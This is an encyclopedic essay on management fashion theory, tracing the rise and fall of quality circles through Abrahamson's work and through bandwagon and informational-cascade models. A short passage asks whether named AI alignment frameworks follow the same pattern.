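# Management fashions and the rise and fall of branded concepts, from total quality management to AI alignment frameworks

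## What a management fashion is, and the example of quality circles

Managers often adopt a new method for running their organizations and drop it a few years later. Organization researchers call such an episode a management fashion when consultants, business writers and other promoters temporarily persuade managers that the method is the most advanced one available. A standard example is the quality circle, a small group of employees, generally six to twelve, who meet regularly to solve problems in their own area of work and so improve the quality of the firm's products.

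Quality circles began in Japan in the early 1960s, according to a business-school thesis, *The Evaluation of Technical Quality Circle Team Performance* (Ammons, 1990). The aerospace manufacturer Lockheed was an early American adopter. According to the business encyclopedia Reference for Business, Lockheed set up circles in its own factories from 1974 after a tour of Japanese plants, and within two years it estimated that 15 of them had saved nearly $3 million, about six dollars for every dollar spent. The American version left out much of the Japanese one. *Quality Circles After the Fad* (Lawler and Mohrman, 1985), which drew on studies of many programmes, noted that Japanese circles put more weight on statistical quality control, often met in the employees' own time, and usually belonged to firms that paid everyone a bonus for company performance. American circles could only make proposals,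 which managers could accept or ignore.

### The rise and fall in figures

In *Management Fashion*, the article that gave the field its usual definition, Abrahamson (1996) traced the rise and fall of quality circles in American publications. The yearly number of articles on quality circles in ABI Inform, a database of business publications, grew rapidly in the early 1980s, turned down after 1983 and was back to its earlier level by 1986. Researchers call such a count a print-media indicator. It measures what people published about a technique, which may differ from what firms did with it. Abrahamson also measured the thickness of the annual proceedings of the International Association of Quality Circles, a body of practitioners and consultants, and found that it rose and fell in the same bell-shaped pattern.

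His data on what firms did came from other people and vary in quality. The most reliable figure comes from a 1982 New York Stock Exchange survey, in which nearly a third of US organizations with more than 500 employees reported adopting circles between 1980 and 1982. Lawler and Mohrman report from the same survey that 44% of companies of that size had a programme and that nearly three in four of those programmes had started after 1980, which also works out to about a third.

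The best-known figure, that 90% of the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue) adopted circles, is an estimate. Lawler and Mohrman, its source, wrote that "no hard data are available". One copy of their article in circulation omits the percent sign and prints "over 90" of the 500 companies. That would be 18%, which is hard to reconcile with the 44% adoption rate among all firms with more than 500 employees, so 90% is more likely what they meant. The figure for the collapse comes from a survey by Castorina and Wood, who found in 1988 that more than 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that had adopted circles in the 1980s had abandoned them by 1987. Abrahamson cites this result without the sample size, so it is better evidence that most of them dropped circles than of any exact share.

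Outside that group of very large companies, the record is more mixed. *Reforming Management*, in the Wilson Quarterly, summarizes a 1993 US Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of nearly 6,000 firms, in which only 42% had adopted any of about half a dozen fashionable practices, including quality circles. Among adopters, the energy company in Ammons's thesis started circles in 1981 and still had 127 teams in his data for 1989. In Britain, Hill's *Quality Circles in the UK* (1986) found that 40% of the programmes he followed were unequivocally still running. The others ended mainly because of site closures or redundancies, which are not evidence of whether circles worked, or because they lacked support from senior management.

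Related practices did even better. In *How Common is Workplace Transformation and Who Adopts it?* (1994), Osterman grouped quality circles with teams, job rotation and total quality management (a company-wide programme for improving quality). He estimated that about 35% of private establishments with 50 or more employees made substantial use of flexible work organization in 1992. In *Work Reorganization in an Era of Restructuring* (2000), he found that high-performance work practices kept spreading rapidly up to 1997. Because these surveys measured several practices together, they cannot show how many quality circles survived, but they give reason to doubt that group problem-solving at work ended when the label fell out of use.

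### Technique, label and rhetoric

*Clashing Fashions and Institutions* (Abrahamson, Chang and colleagues, 2015) describes a management technique as a label that stands for a prescription in words, which an organization can carry out to turn its inputs into outputs. The label "quality circle" stands for a prescription with a goal, better products, and a means, meetings in which workers discuss how to achieve it. The label and the prescription are separable, so a firm can change the meetings or stop using the label without doing both.

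Rhetoric is the spoken and written case for using a technique. It has to convince managers that they face a serious problem and that the technique is an efficient way to deal with it. *Caution Quality Circles Ahead*, an American article from the period, argues that the country's position in world markets is poor, customers reject American goods and workers increasingly dislike their jobs, so management "cannot afford to allow this idea to fail". Abrahamson paraphrases a cruder argument that Japanese firms had circles during the Japanese economic miracle, so American firms should install them and expect a miracle of their own. Rhetoric can also be well founded. Abrahamson gives the example of job enrichment, the redesign of jobs to make them more varied and responsible, as a fashion backed by a solid body of research.

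### Abrahamson's definition

Abrahamson defines a management fashion as a fairly short-lived shared belief, spread by fashion setters, that a technique "leads rational management progress".

A management fashion is a *collective belief*, shared by a large or small group. It is distinct from the technique itself and from the number of firms using it. A company can profess the belief while changing little on the shop floor.

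Abrahamson argues that the belief is *relatively transitory* because shareholders, employees and others with a stake in a firm expect its managers to keep adopting newer and better methods. If everyone admired the same technique for thirty years, management would not appear to be improving. Staw and Epstein (2000) observed that all but the most recent techniques had fallen from favour, and that writers who found the old ones deficient praised the current ones.

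*Fashion setters* are the consultants, management gurus, business schools and business publishers that produce and spread management ideas. Abrahamson makes them part of the definition because the use of a technique can follow a bell-shaped curve for reasons other than fashion. A government might require a technique and later withdraw the requirement, or firms might adopt one to cope with a change in their markets and drop it when the market changes back.

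*Rational* refers to the expectation that managers use efficient means to important ends, and *progress* to the expectation that they use new and improved means over time. What counts as an improvement also changes, from quality to speed or flexibility, so progress has no fixed end point. The label "fashion" describes how belief in a technique spread and lapsed, so a fashionable technique may be useless or excellent.

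### Fads and institutions

Many writers use "fad" and "fashion" interchangeably. Dale, Elkjaer and colleagues (2001), in *Fad, fashion and fit*, reviewed the literature and complained that it lacked precision, especially about fashion. They treat the two as stages, the first being a fad, a burst of enthusiasm for a vague new idea that its users drop if it disappoints. A fashion requires more of the organization, which pilots the idea and then changes how people behave. They placed quality circles on the border between the two.

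Sociologists of crowds and collective behaviour draw a different distinction between fads and fashions, based on what makes them spread. In their sense, a fad spreads through chance and imitation, without a market of promoters. Firms copy one another, and each adoption adds to the pressure on the firms that have not yet adopted, regardless of how much the technique benefits its users. This self-reinforcing growth is called a bandwagon. Quality circles were promoted by consultants, an association and the business press, so they count as a fashion by this test, though imitation surely played a part too.

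The opposite outcome is an institution, a practice so settled that people take it for granted. Abrahamson and colleagues draw an example from a history of early corporate welfare schemes. Around 1900, American firms experimented with company churches, company towns and "sociological departments", which went out of fashion. Employee vacations date from the same period but lasted, and hardly anyone now thinks of them as a management technique. The two outcomes imply opposite trends in the hazard rate, the risk that a technique disappears given how long it has already lasted. That risk should rise with age if fashion alone is at work, because promoters need to clear away old products to sell new ones, and fall if techniques become institutions.

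### Why the older theory could not explain abandonment

Researchers studied how new practices spread before fashion theory existed, and most of them assumed that innovations and their spread benefit the people who adopt them. Abrahamson (1991), in *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, called this assumption a pro-innovation bias. Researchers who start from it have trouble asking when inefficient practices spread or when organizations reject efficient ones.

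The benefits of quality circles can't easily explain both their spread and their abandonment. If circles raised quality or cut costs, it is odd that four in five of the large adopters gave them up so soon, and if they did little good, it is unclear why companies adopted them.

A reasonable defence of the older theory is that firms learn by trying, and Lawler and Mohrman supply much of the material for it. Circles were cheap to try. A company could buy a standard package with training included, start with a few groups, give up no managerial authority, and end the programme if it caused trouble. Problems then appeared in a fairly regular order. Middle managers, who had no part in the circles, resisted or delayed the proposals. Managers approved ideas with fanfare and never carried them out. Groups solved the easy problems and ran short of others, while members began to ask for a share of the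 savings. As programmes grew, so did the cost of training and meetings, and the early savings often turned out smaller than first estimated. Lawler and Mohrman considered this combination of cost and disappointment the most serious single threat to a programme's survival.

That explains a good part of the fall, which means that results mattered, but it explains less of the rise. In several companies that Lawler and Mohrman studied, the chief executive had seen a television programme or read a magazine article about circles and told the personnel department to start some. Adopters also did not always collect evidence on how well circles worked. In *Use of Quality Control Circles in the Federal Government* (1981), the audit office of the US Congress (GAO) reported that federal agencies were adopting circles rapidly but were not routinely setting up systematic ways to evaluate them.

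Ammons cites a 1986 review that judged most published evaluations of quality circles seriously flawed at best, partly because sponsors reported expected savings instead of actual ones. His own figures, which used actual costs and savings, put average net savings in 1988 and 1989 at more than seven times costs for every category of team. Because these figures come from one company that had kept its circles going, they show that circles could pay for themselves but not how often they did.

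Ammons put the number of active circles in Japan at about one million in 1990, after most large American adopters had given up. Cole (1991), in *Strategies For Learning*, compared small-group work in Japan, Sweden and the United States and found that the movement lasted in some countries and faded quickly in others. The merit of the idea cannot explain this difference by itself. The bonuses and statistical training that American firms omitted might explain some of it, and so might differences in national institutions.

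Fashion theory grew out of this gap. It started from the study of dress, and in 1979 the management scholar Henry Mintzberg had compared swings between centralized and decentralized organization to the movement of hemlines. Abrahamson thought the comparison misleading if applied in full. Clothes need only look attractive and modern, whereas a management technique must look efficient, and managers also want techniques because real changes, such as Japanese competition, leave their firms performing worse than they should. He added a claim from institutional theory, the study of how organizations conform to what society expects of them, that managers who cannot easily tell what a technique achieves adopt what others believe to be effective. Institutional theorists mostly assume this difficulty rather than demonstrate it, but the weak evaluations of quality circles fit the assumption.

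The pattern is also much older than the 1980s. Articles on employee stock ownership rose and fell three times between 1914 and 1986. In *The Emergence and Prevalence of Employee Management Rhetorics*, Abrahamson counted articles from 1875 to 1992 on successive schools of thought about managing employees, from welfare work and scientific management to organization culture and quality. He tested whether their popularity followed the performance problems they promised to solve or the long upswings and downswings of the economy, and concluded that the two explanations complement each other.

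### AI alignment and its named frameworks

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of this work has reached the public under distinctive names. A named framework is an alignment research programme or safety policy known by such a name, such as AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Like a management technique, a named framework ties a goal and a means to a label, and people may have to decide whether to back it while its results are still hard to judge. But consultants sold quality circles as a finished method, while a research programme is partly an attempt to find out whether a method works, and researchers who drop one after a bad result are doing their job. A short life therefore proves little in either field. The question is whether named frameworks rise and fall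 because of their results or because of novelty, with attention passing to the next label whatever the last one delivered.

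## The view that promoters make fashions

Consultants, a practitioners' association and the business press all helped spread quality circles through American industry. Abrahamson, a professor at Columbia University, built his theory of management fashion around promoters of this kind. In his account, an industry produces fashions for managers, much as record companies and film studios produce popular culture. The industry has a steady market because managers are under constant pressure to show that they are improving.

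### Why managers keep needing new techniques

Abrahamson began from a 1977 argument by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. Shareholders, employees and others who support an organization expect its managers to run it rationally, but often nobody can be sure which ends matter most or which means serve them best. Managers can still look rational if they use, or appear to use, techniques that their supporters already believe to be efficient. If they don't, supporters tend to withdraw, and the organization becomes more likely to fail. A firm therefore has a reason to hold quality-circle meetings even if they don't improve its products.

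Under this norm of rationality alone, a manager who already looks rational has no reason to change anything. The norm of progress gives managers a reason to change. Abrahamson modeled it on science, where researchers keep revising both their theories and their standards for judging theories. Under both norms, no belief about the best technique can last long.

He acknowledged that shareholders might consider a manager reckless for adopting a new technique that departs from tried and tested practice. The theory therefore depends on promoters to persuade them that this particular technique is an improvement. Once promoters have spread that belief, a manager can adopt the technique without looking like a deviant.

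Abrahamson also proposed a test. If the norms create the market, countries with stronger norms of progress should have more fashions, and shorter ones. He thought the United States was a likely case because its culture treats people as adaptable and looks to the future, and he pointed to its large market for self-help books. He did not carry out the test, but his argument needs it because, without a separate measure of the norms, frequent fashions would be the only evidence for the norms that are supposed to cause them.

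### Quality circles through the four steps

The supply side of the theory comes from Paul Hirsch, who in 1972 described how publishers, record companies and film studios stand between artists and the public. Artists create far more work than the public sees. Talent scouts select a little of it, editors and producers rework it for a market, and the companies advertise it and promote it to critics. Abrahamson applied these four steps to management.

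**Creation.** Most new techniques probably come from managers. The organization theorist Jay Galbraith wrote that he knew of no new form of organization that theorists had invented, and that they instead recorded and named what practitioners did. Japanese companies, for example, had run quality circles for more than a decade before Lockheed's visitors saw them. Promoters invent some techniques themselves, as the Boston Consulting Group did with its matrix for sorting a company's businesses. They may also revive a forgotten technique, which satisfies the norm of progress as well as an invention does.

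**Selection.** Promoters then choose which techniques to back. Abrahamson admitted that "virtually nothing is known" about this step, but he suggested that promoters begin with only a dim sense of what managers want and learn from what sells. He compared this to car design. When some buyers took to rounded bodies in the 1980s, others came to like them too, and designers learned that they could make the next year's model even rounder. Foreign competition had already made product quality a worry, so quality circles, a Japanese method for improving it, were an obvious candidate. Their success guided the next choice, and Abrahamson treated them as a forerunner of total quality management.

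**Processing.** Publishers edit manuscripts, and promoters develop the rhetoric for a technique. Promoters must identify a performance gap, a shortfall between how an organization performs and how it should, and frighten or entice managers into caring about it. For quality circles, they pointed to lost markets as the gap and to Japan as proof that the technique would close it. They must also present the technique as an advance on what managers already do. Japan's success probably helped here too, by making its methods look like the future. Abrahamson noted that some writers cite or miscite academic research to make a case look scientific. Better writers disclose a revived technique's earlier successes and failures.

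**Dissemination.** Finally, the case has to reach managers. *Going in Circles with Quality Circles?*, an article on management development, described this step as it was happening. It listed IBM, General Motors, Lockheed and American Express among the firms with effective circles, and reported that "waves of favourable publicity" were leading other executives to consider them. It also criticized press reports for seldom warning top managers of potential problems. It is harder to establish whether such coverage causes adoption. Abrahamson cited a study of hospitals by Burns and Wholey (1993), in which press coverage of matrix management, an arrangement that gives employees two lines of reporting, correlated with its adoption. But journalists also write about what hospitals are already doing, so the correlation cannot show which came first.

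### The race among promoters

Promoters compete to be seen as ahead. To keep that reputation, a consultancy or guru has to sense what managers are beginning to want, build a case for a technique that fits, and present it to managers before rivals do. This competition gives promoters their own reason to keep fashions short, since a firm that sells what everyone else sells can hardly claim to lead.

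Abrahamson thought that managers and the wider public would see slow promoters as lagging behind progress, marginal to business and undeserving of support. He had business schools in mind, and his article is partly a warning to his own profession. He quoted the management scholar Janice Beyer, who doubted that an "occasional trickle of concepts" from scholars to managers could justify paying for so many professors and doctoral programmes. In 1994 Dean and Bowen had urged colleagues to study total quality management because the field would lose credibility with managers if it ignored the subject. Abrahamson wanted academics to study how fashions form and then to take part, by testing techniques early and writing about them in language that managers read.

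The evidence that academics lag is mixed. Abrahamson relied on a 1988 study by Barley, Meyer and Gash of writing about corporate culture, in which the popular management press appeared to shape academic language rather than the reverse. He allowed that academics might have borrowed managers' language to influence them. Spell (1999), in *Where do management fashions come from, and how long do they stay?*, counted publications on five techniques, including quality circles, and found support for the view that fashions appear in the popular press first. But *Popular concepts and the business management press*, which followed four concepts over 18 years, including total quality and outsourcing, found no general time lag between scholarly and other publications. The patterns varied by concept and type of publication. *The diffusion of management fads* (2021), which traced eight techniques through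 academic and practitioner journals over more than 50 years, also disputed the supposed gap between the two communities. The general claim that business schools come last is therefore too strong, and Abrahamson left the question of whether lagging does them lasting harm to later research.

Abrahamson and Piazza (2020), in *A Review of the Fads and Fashion Literature for the Digital Age*, observe that social media and constant internet access have radically changed how practitioners find new practices and how promoters broadcast them. The four steps may still apply, but the magazines and journals that Abrahamson treated as gatekeepers in 1996 no longer control access to the same degree.

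### What managers get from a bestseller

The German organization scholar Alfred Kieser (1997) described management fashion as an arena in which book authors, publishers, seminar organizers and business-school professors perform. Each makes the arena more attractive in a different way, and the more attractive it is, the faster a fashion spreads. In his view, the best way to speed up a fashion is a management bestseller written in a particular kind of rhetoric.

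Kieser also argued that fashionable principles help the companies that adopt them to restructure. They make it simpler to start and define the project, and they help people coordinate sub-projects that run side by side. They are useful weapons in the internal politics of carrying the project out, and afterwards they help the organization look rational. For example, if a company tells its factories, sales force and accounts office to reorganize at the same time, a book that all three have read gives them a common vocabulary and gives the chief executive a way to justify the change.

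Managers can get these benefits even if the book's claims about performance are false. The managers Kieser describes are therefore less gullible than the buyers in many accounts of fashion, because they get something real for their money even when the technique does nothing for quality or cost. It would also follow that the benefits wear out. After a label has been used in the politics of one reorganization, people associate it with who won and who lost, so the next reorganization is easier to launch under another name.

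### Where management differs from dress

In his 1991 article, Abrahamson adopted the sociologist Herbert Blumer's argument that collective taste explains demand for fashion. By 1996 he thought this was wrong for management, and argued instead that two sets of forces compete to shape what managers want. This change is the main difference between the two versions of his theory.

The psychological reasons for following management fashions also apply to clothing. People want to look individual and up to date without looking odd, and a fashion lets them do this for a while. Disappointed people are ready to believe in a cure, so fashions should be more common when managers' expectations have just failed. People also use fashion to mark their status.

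Technical and economic forces create real performance gaps. When the economy expands, profits depend on investment and automation, so managers look for techniques that get the most from structures and machines. When it contracts, investment pays less, so they turn to techniques that get more from employees. Labour conflict should raise demand for methods that keep workers from joining unions or going on strike. Other gaps come from inside the organization. A company that centralizes gains control but stifles its parts; it then decentralizes, loses control and becomes receptive to centralizing again. In that case, a technique can do what its promoters promised and still go out of favour, because solving one problem made another worse.

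Abrahamson concluded that fashion can be a way of learning. If promoters draw attention to real gaps and offer techniques that close them, managers who follow the fashion adapt to their circumstances. He thought that whether this happens depends partly on whether scholars intervene.

The two sets of explanations are hard to tell apart in any one case. American manufacturers lost sales to Japanese competitors in the early 1980s, which is a performance gap. The competition also left their managers frustrated and looking for a cure, and Abrahamson used it to illustrate the psychological explanation too. Both explanations predict a wave of new techniques at about the same time. Separating them would require knowing whether the firms with the largest quality problems adopted quality circles first, and whether the circles reduced those problems.

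### Distinction

The idea that fashion marks status goes back to the German sociologist Georg Simmel. In *Fashion*, an essay first published in 1904, Simmel (1957) explained fashion by two opposed tendencies, to imitate others and to stand apart from them. An elite takes up a new style, other people copy it to erase the visible difference between classes, and the elite then abandons it for a newer one. The cycle speeds up as wealth increases.

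Abrahamson's account replaces social classes with companies of higher and lower reputation. Managers of highly reputed companies adopt a technique partly to set their companies apart. As less reputed companies copy them, the technique no longer distinguishes the leaders, so new fashions should emerge once low-reputation organizations have adopted the old ones. The leaders should therefore be the first to adopt a technique and the first to abandon it, and they would abandon it because it had become popular, even if it had not produced bad results.

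His proposition covers only adopters, but the same reasoning applies to promoters. A well-known guru gains little from a technique that every local consultant offers. If promoters seek distinction, the most prestigious should abandon a technique while lesser ones are still taking it up, and writing about it could keep increasing after its leading advocates have left. Checking this would require knowing who wrote about the technique each year, as well as how much they wrote.

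The comparison has limits. Simmel held that fashion governs externals, where irrationality does no harm, but a company that drops a money-saving technique to set itself apart loses the savings every year. His mechanism should therefore explain why firms change labels better than why they change working practices, since a firm can drop the name "quality circle" and keep the meetings.

*Management knowledge in the mirror*, an essay on this literature, complains that researchers cite Simmel ceremonially and reduce him to the idea that styles trickle down from the top. In his account, fashion still guides people who deliberately ignore it, so scholars who study other people's fashions cannot consider themselves exempt. The essay notes that research on management fashion itself became fashionable in the 2000s and was old-fashioned about a decade later. It also claims that there is little evidence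 of a technique's effectiveness that does not rely on social judgements, which is overstated. Fashion may well decide which questions scholars ask about quality circles, but anyone can still check whether a team's savings exceeded the cost of its meetings.

### How the tone changed as quality circles rose and fell

Abrahamson and Gregory Fairchild (1999) studied the quality-circle fashion through published writing that recommended or discredited circles. They reported on the fashion's life cycle, its triggers, and the kind of learning it encouraged.

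They found that different types of promoter began, continued and stopped promoting quality circles at different times, and used these differences to explain why the life cycles of fashions vary. Several groups contribute to the yearly total of articles, so a fashion will last longer if one group takes over as another loses interest, and will collapse if they all leave together. David and Strang (2006) later found that the kind of consultant who promoted total quality management also changed between its rise and its fall.

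The two researchers concluded that quality circles took off because of a unique combination of forces inside and outside the market for management ideas. Anxiety or excitement had made managers less cautious. Simplified reasoning, such as inferring from Japan's success that circles worked, replaced evidence. Job enrichment, the previous fashion in their sequence of techniques, had collapsed and left room for a new one. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Abrahamson's earlier propositions. If each fashion needs its own historical accident, regular forces such as the business cycle can explain the general climate but not which technique rises or when.

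The best-known finding is that language was emotional, enthusiastic and unreasoned during the upswing and more reasoned, unemotional and qualified during the downswing. Abrahamson and Fairchild took this as evidence of what the organization theorists Barbara Levitt and James March call superstitious learning, in which people have a vivid sense of learning something but are wrong about which actions produced which results. Managers who installed quality circles because Japanese firms had both circles and high quality may have felt that they had learned the cause of Japanese quality, when they had learned only that the two occurred together.

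The change of tone could also reflect ordinary learning. Nobody had much American experience of quality circles in 1980, but by 1985 there were many programmes to examine, and writers would naturally become more careful as results came in. The pattern looks superstitious only if that caution disappears and enthusiasm returns when the next technique arrives. Checking this requires following several techniques in succession.

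### Five techniques in a row

Abrahamson and Micki Eisenman (2008) did this for the language of five successive techniques: management by objectives (managers set goals and judge people against them), job enrichment, quality circles, total quality management, and business process reengineering (the redesign of work processes from scratch, often with large layoffs). They wanted to know whether such waves are separate accidents, as models without promoters tend to imply, or whether each fashion builds on the one before. Blumer had argued that each does, because every success shows designers where taste is heading. Car proportions, for example, changed only slightly from year to year, but between 1925 and 1973 roofs came down by two and a half feet.

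They analyzed 12,174 abstracts of articles published between January 1971 and August 2000. They built a dictionary with two categories from the words that appeared more than 30 times. Rational words, such as "forecast", "deadline" and "efficiency", reflect the idea that managers raise output through formal procedures and rewards. Normative words, such as "commitment", "coach" and "belonging", reflect the idea that managers raise output by shaping what employees think and feel. "Rational" here describes a subject, not the quality of an argument, so these counts measure something different from the tone of the quality-circle literature. Two coders sorted the words, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

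The researchers then used a computer to count the rational and normative words. For management by objectives, there were 2.3 rational words for every normative one. The ratio fell to 1.2 for job enrichment, then rose with each new technique, to 1.3 for quality circles, 1.8 for total quality management and 2.2 for reengineering. When the researchers split the years into three periods, they found no similar drift within the life of a single technique, so the language changed because one fashion replaced another. They also reanalysed another team's expert ratings of 16 techniques and found a comparable surge of normative themes followed by a gradual decline.

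A steady direction over four fashions is hard to explain by chance alone, but it does not show that promoters set the direction. Earlier researchers had linked swings between the two kinds of language to long upswings and downswings in the economy, and managers' changing circumstances might have caused the shift in language.

To measure novelty, Abrahamson and Eisenman counted the different words that the abstracts on each pair of techniques had in common and divided by the number in the smaller vocabulary. Techniques that directly followed one another overlapped by about 65% on average, and the other pairs by about 77%. The more fashions lay between two techniques, the more words they shared. Abrahamson and Eisenman suggested that promoters need fresh words to make a technique look different from the one managers are tiring of, and can return to older words once people have forgotten them.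 Quality circles and reengineering would then both look like progress when they appeared, even though the balance of rational and normative language shifted only gradually.

This second result is weaker than the first. Five techniques make only ten pairs, four of them neighbours. The measure also depends on the amount of text, because a long set of abstracts will contain most of the words in a short one regardless of their styles. The researchers called the support for the measure's validity weak but consistent. In one of their checks, the three techniques with mainly normative content should have resembled each other more than the average pair did, but the difference was slight (0.73 against 0.72).

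### Worren's objection

Soon after the 1996 article appeared, Nicolay Worren objected that the theory gives too little weight to the merit of the techniques. A technique may spread because it solves a problem that many firms share, and decline when the problem is solved or when managers find out where it does not work. Consultants and journalists would then mostly be passing on information. On that view, the four steps describe how the information spreads, and the norms of rationality and progress amount to managers wanting to do their jobs better.

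In *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths*, Abrahamson (1996) replied that Worren's comments were typical of one group of his article's readers, who asked how he dared to suggest that psychological and social forces had any influence on which innovations become popular. A second group congratulated him on exposing unethical consultants. He thought both groups had missed the main point, that management fashion deserves serious attention "precisely because" it is not only a psychological and social phenomenon.

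Abrahamson describes his article accurately. It gives performance gaps as much space as psychology, and it names job enrichment as a fashion with solid research behind it. But he answered an extreme form of the objection. A critic can accept that psychology has some influence and still think that merit explains most of what happens, and the article offers no way to decide how much each contributes. It also allows for fashions driven mainly by real performance gaps and others driven mainly by psychological vulnerability, so almost any single case will fit it.

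A better test would combine evidence on what promoters published about a technique, which organizations adopted it, and what it did for them. Few researchers have combined even two of these. Abrahamson and Michigan, in *The interrelation between supply and demand in the market for management fashions*, note that most have studied either the promoters' output or the users' adoption. Of the few who examined both, some found that the two influenced each other and others did not.

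## The view that imitation alone is enough

Several researchers have built formal models in which firms only watch one another, and a technique booms and sometimes collapses although nobody is selling it. These models describe fads rather than fashions, and they can't show that promoters played no part in the spread of quality circles. But if imitation alone can produce the same rapid rise in adoption, the rise is not by itself evidence of promotion.

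### The bandwagon model

Abrahamson and Rosenkopf (1993), in *Institutional and Competitive Bandwagons*, described two pressures that grow as more organizations adopt a technique. Under institutional pressure, managers who have not adopted fear looking different from the many who have. Under competitive pressure, they fear falling below the average if their competitors turn out to profit. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson (1999), in *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion*, restate the rule by which an organization decides:

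B = I + A × n

Here I is the organization's own estimate of the technique's return, which may be negative; n is the number or proportion of organizations that had adopted it by the end of the previous round; and A is the level of ambiguity, meaning how hard it is to tell what the technique achieves. The organization adopts if B is greater than zero. If a round brings new adopters, n rises and the remaining organizations decide again. Otherwise, the process stops.

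Suppose ten organizations estimate their own returns from a technique at 0.05, −0.05, −0.15 and so on down to −0.85, so that only the first expects to gain. With ambiguity set at 1, each organization adds the share that has already adopted to its own estimate, and adopts if the total is positive. The first adopts on its own estimate, which makes the share 0.1. The second adds 0.1 to its −0.05, gets 0.05 and adopts. That raises the share to 0.2, which is enough for the third, at −0.15. Each adoption leads to the next, until the tenth organization adopts because nine others have. The average of their own estimates is −0.40.

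With ambiguity at 0.5, the first adopter creates a pressure of only 0.05. The second organization's B is exactly zero, so it stays out and the process ends. Values in between give these results:

| Ambiguity | Adopters out of ten | Adopters' average expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 3 | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | 5 | −0.15 |
| 0.95 | 10 | −0.40 |

A small rise in ambiguity, from 0.9 to 0.95, doubles the number of adopters. A small change in one organization's estimate can matter even more. If the second organization's estimate were −0.15 instead of −0.05, the bandwagon would stop after one adopter even with ambiguity at 1, although the group's average estimate would fall only from −0.40 to −0.41. In Abrahamson and Rosenkopf's simulations, minor differences between groups of organizations also had major effects on whether a bandwagon occurred, how far it went and how long it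 lasted. A technique could therefore spread widely in one industry but not in another without being any better suited to the first.

In the 1999 version of the model, bandwagons occurred even when firms heard how the early adopters had fared. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson simulated twenty organizations, most of which expected a loss and would in fact make one, and let news of the adopters' average profits reach the others after a delay of one to six rounds. The delay mattered only when ambiguity was between roughly 0.10 and 0.60, where slower news gave more organizations time to join. Below that range few joined anyway, and above it the number of adopters outweighed the bad news. This result follows partly from the formula, which gave news of profits a weight of one minus the ambiguity. How far it applies to real firms depends on how ambiguous the returns to a technique are, which nobody can observe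 directly.

They also gave organizations different reputations. At moderate ambiguity, bandwagons spread further if organizations with good reputations adopted first, but at high ambiguity it mattered little which organizations did.

The model explains a rise much better than a fall. The 1993 article also covered how many organizations keep a technique, but the 1999 version leaves abandonment out because its dynamics are much more complex. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson suggest that ambiguity might fall as adoption spreads. If all ten organizations in the example have adopted at ambiguity 1, experience then cuts ambiguity to 0.5, and organizations use the same rule for keeping the technique as for adopting it, six keep it after one round, then four, then three, and finally two. Each round of abandonment leads to more, just as adoption did, but something has to start the process, and the most likely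 cause is that managers have learned what the technique does.

Some evidence suggests that late adopters have different reasons from early ones. The multidivisional structure, which gives each of a company's businesses its own division, was supposed to suit diversified companies. Rumelt found in 1974 that diversified companies were more likely to adopt it from the 1940s to the 1960s, but not afterwards. Tolbert and Zucker (1983) found that the first American cities to reform their civil services did so to become more efficient, while later ones followed what had become accepted practice. Imitation would explain these findings, but so would a persuasive sales campaign that began after the first adopters had succeeded.

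A more direct test would be to ask managers what they expected from a technique when they adopted it. If fear of looking different drives a bandwagon, late adopters should privately expect less benefit than early ones, and many should expect a loss. If promoters have spread a collective belief in the technique, late adopters should expect about as much benefit as early ones.

### Informational cascades

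In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) modelled imitation among people who place no value on conforming. These people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has private, imperfect information about whether it is worthwhile, and can see what earlier people chose but not what they knew. An informational cascade begins when it becomes sensible to copy earlier choices regardless of one's own information.

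Suppose that a technique is equally likely to be worthwhile or worthless, that each manager's private indication is right 70% of the time, and that a manager with evenly balanced evidence flips a coin. Suppose also that the technique is in fact worthwhile. The first manager adopts it if her indication is favourable, which happens 70% of the time. The second can infer her indication from her choice. He makes the same choice if his own indication agrees with hers, and flips a coin if it doesn't, because the two cancel out.

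- Both adopt with probability 0.7 × 0.7, plus half of 0.7 × 0.3, which is 0.49 + 0.105 = 0.595.
- Both refuse with probability 0.3 × 0.3, plus half of 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195.
- They choose differently with the remaining probability, 0.21.

If the first two managers both adopted, the third adopts even if his own indication is unfavourable. His indication cancels the first manager's favourable one, and the second manager's adoption is still evidence in favour, because someone who adopts is more likely than not to have had a favourable indication. Since the third manager would have adopted either way, the fourth learns nothing from his choice and is in the same position as he was, as is everyone after them. If the first two both refused, a cascade of refusals starts in the same way. If they disagreed, their choices cancel out and the third manager decides as if he were the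 first.

One of the two cascades eventually begins, and the chance that it is the wrong one is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 0.247. By symmetry, the chance is the same if the technique is worthless.

A manager who relied only on her own indication would be wrong 30% of the time, and a long line of managers watching one another does hardly better. If 101 of them pooled their indications and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than once in a thousand cases. The managers have the information between them, but their choices stop revealing it once a cascade begins, and the chance that none has begun after four managers is only about 4%.

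Good techniques can also fail this way, when two early refusals lead everyone else to refuse. Studies of management fashion will rarely pick up such cases, because hardly anyone writes articles about a technique nobody adopted.

A cascade rests on so little information that a little more can break it. Suppose a hundred managers have adopted a technique in a cascade, and then one bad trial, no more reliable than a private indication, becomes public. The next manager with an unfavourable indication now has two pieces of evidence against the technique, and refuses it. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrasted this with conformity enforced by penalties for deviants, which becomes harder to shift the longer it lasts. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), lists poor use of information, inaccurate decisions and fragile mass behaviour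 as general findings of the theoretical models.

In the bandwagon model, by contrast, adoption becomes harder to reverse as it spreads. In the ten-organization example at ambiguity 1, bad news that lowered every estimate by 0.1 would have stopped even the first organization from adopting if it had come at the outset, but it would not make any organization leave once all ten had adopted. A well-publicized failure in the middle of a boom could therefore help distinguish the two, since it should halt a cascade but have little effect on a strong bandwagon.

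The basic cascade model only partly fits quality circles. In the model, people see others' choices but never the results, whereas American managers could read about other firms' savings and cheaply try a few circles themselves, though the evidence from both was often weak. The cascade explanation would fail if managers' own assessments predicted adoption as well late in the boom as at its start.

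### Copying the most successful firm

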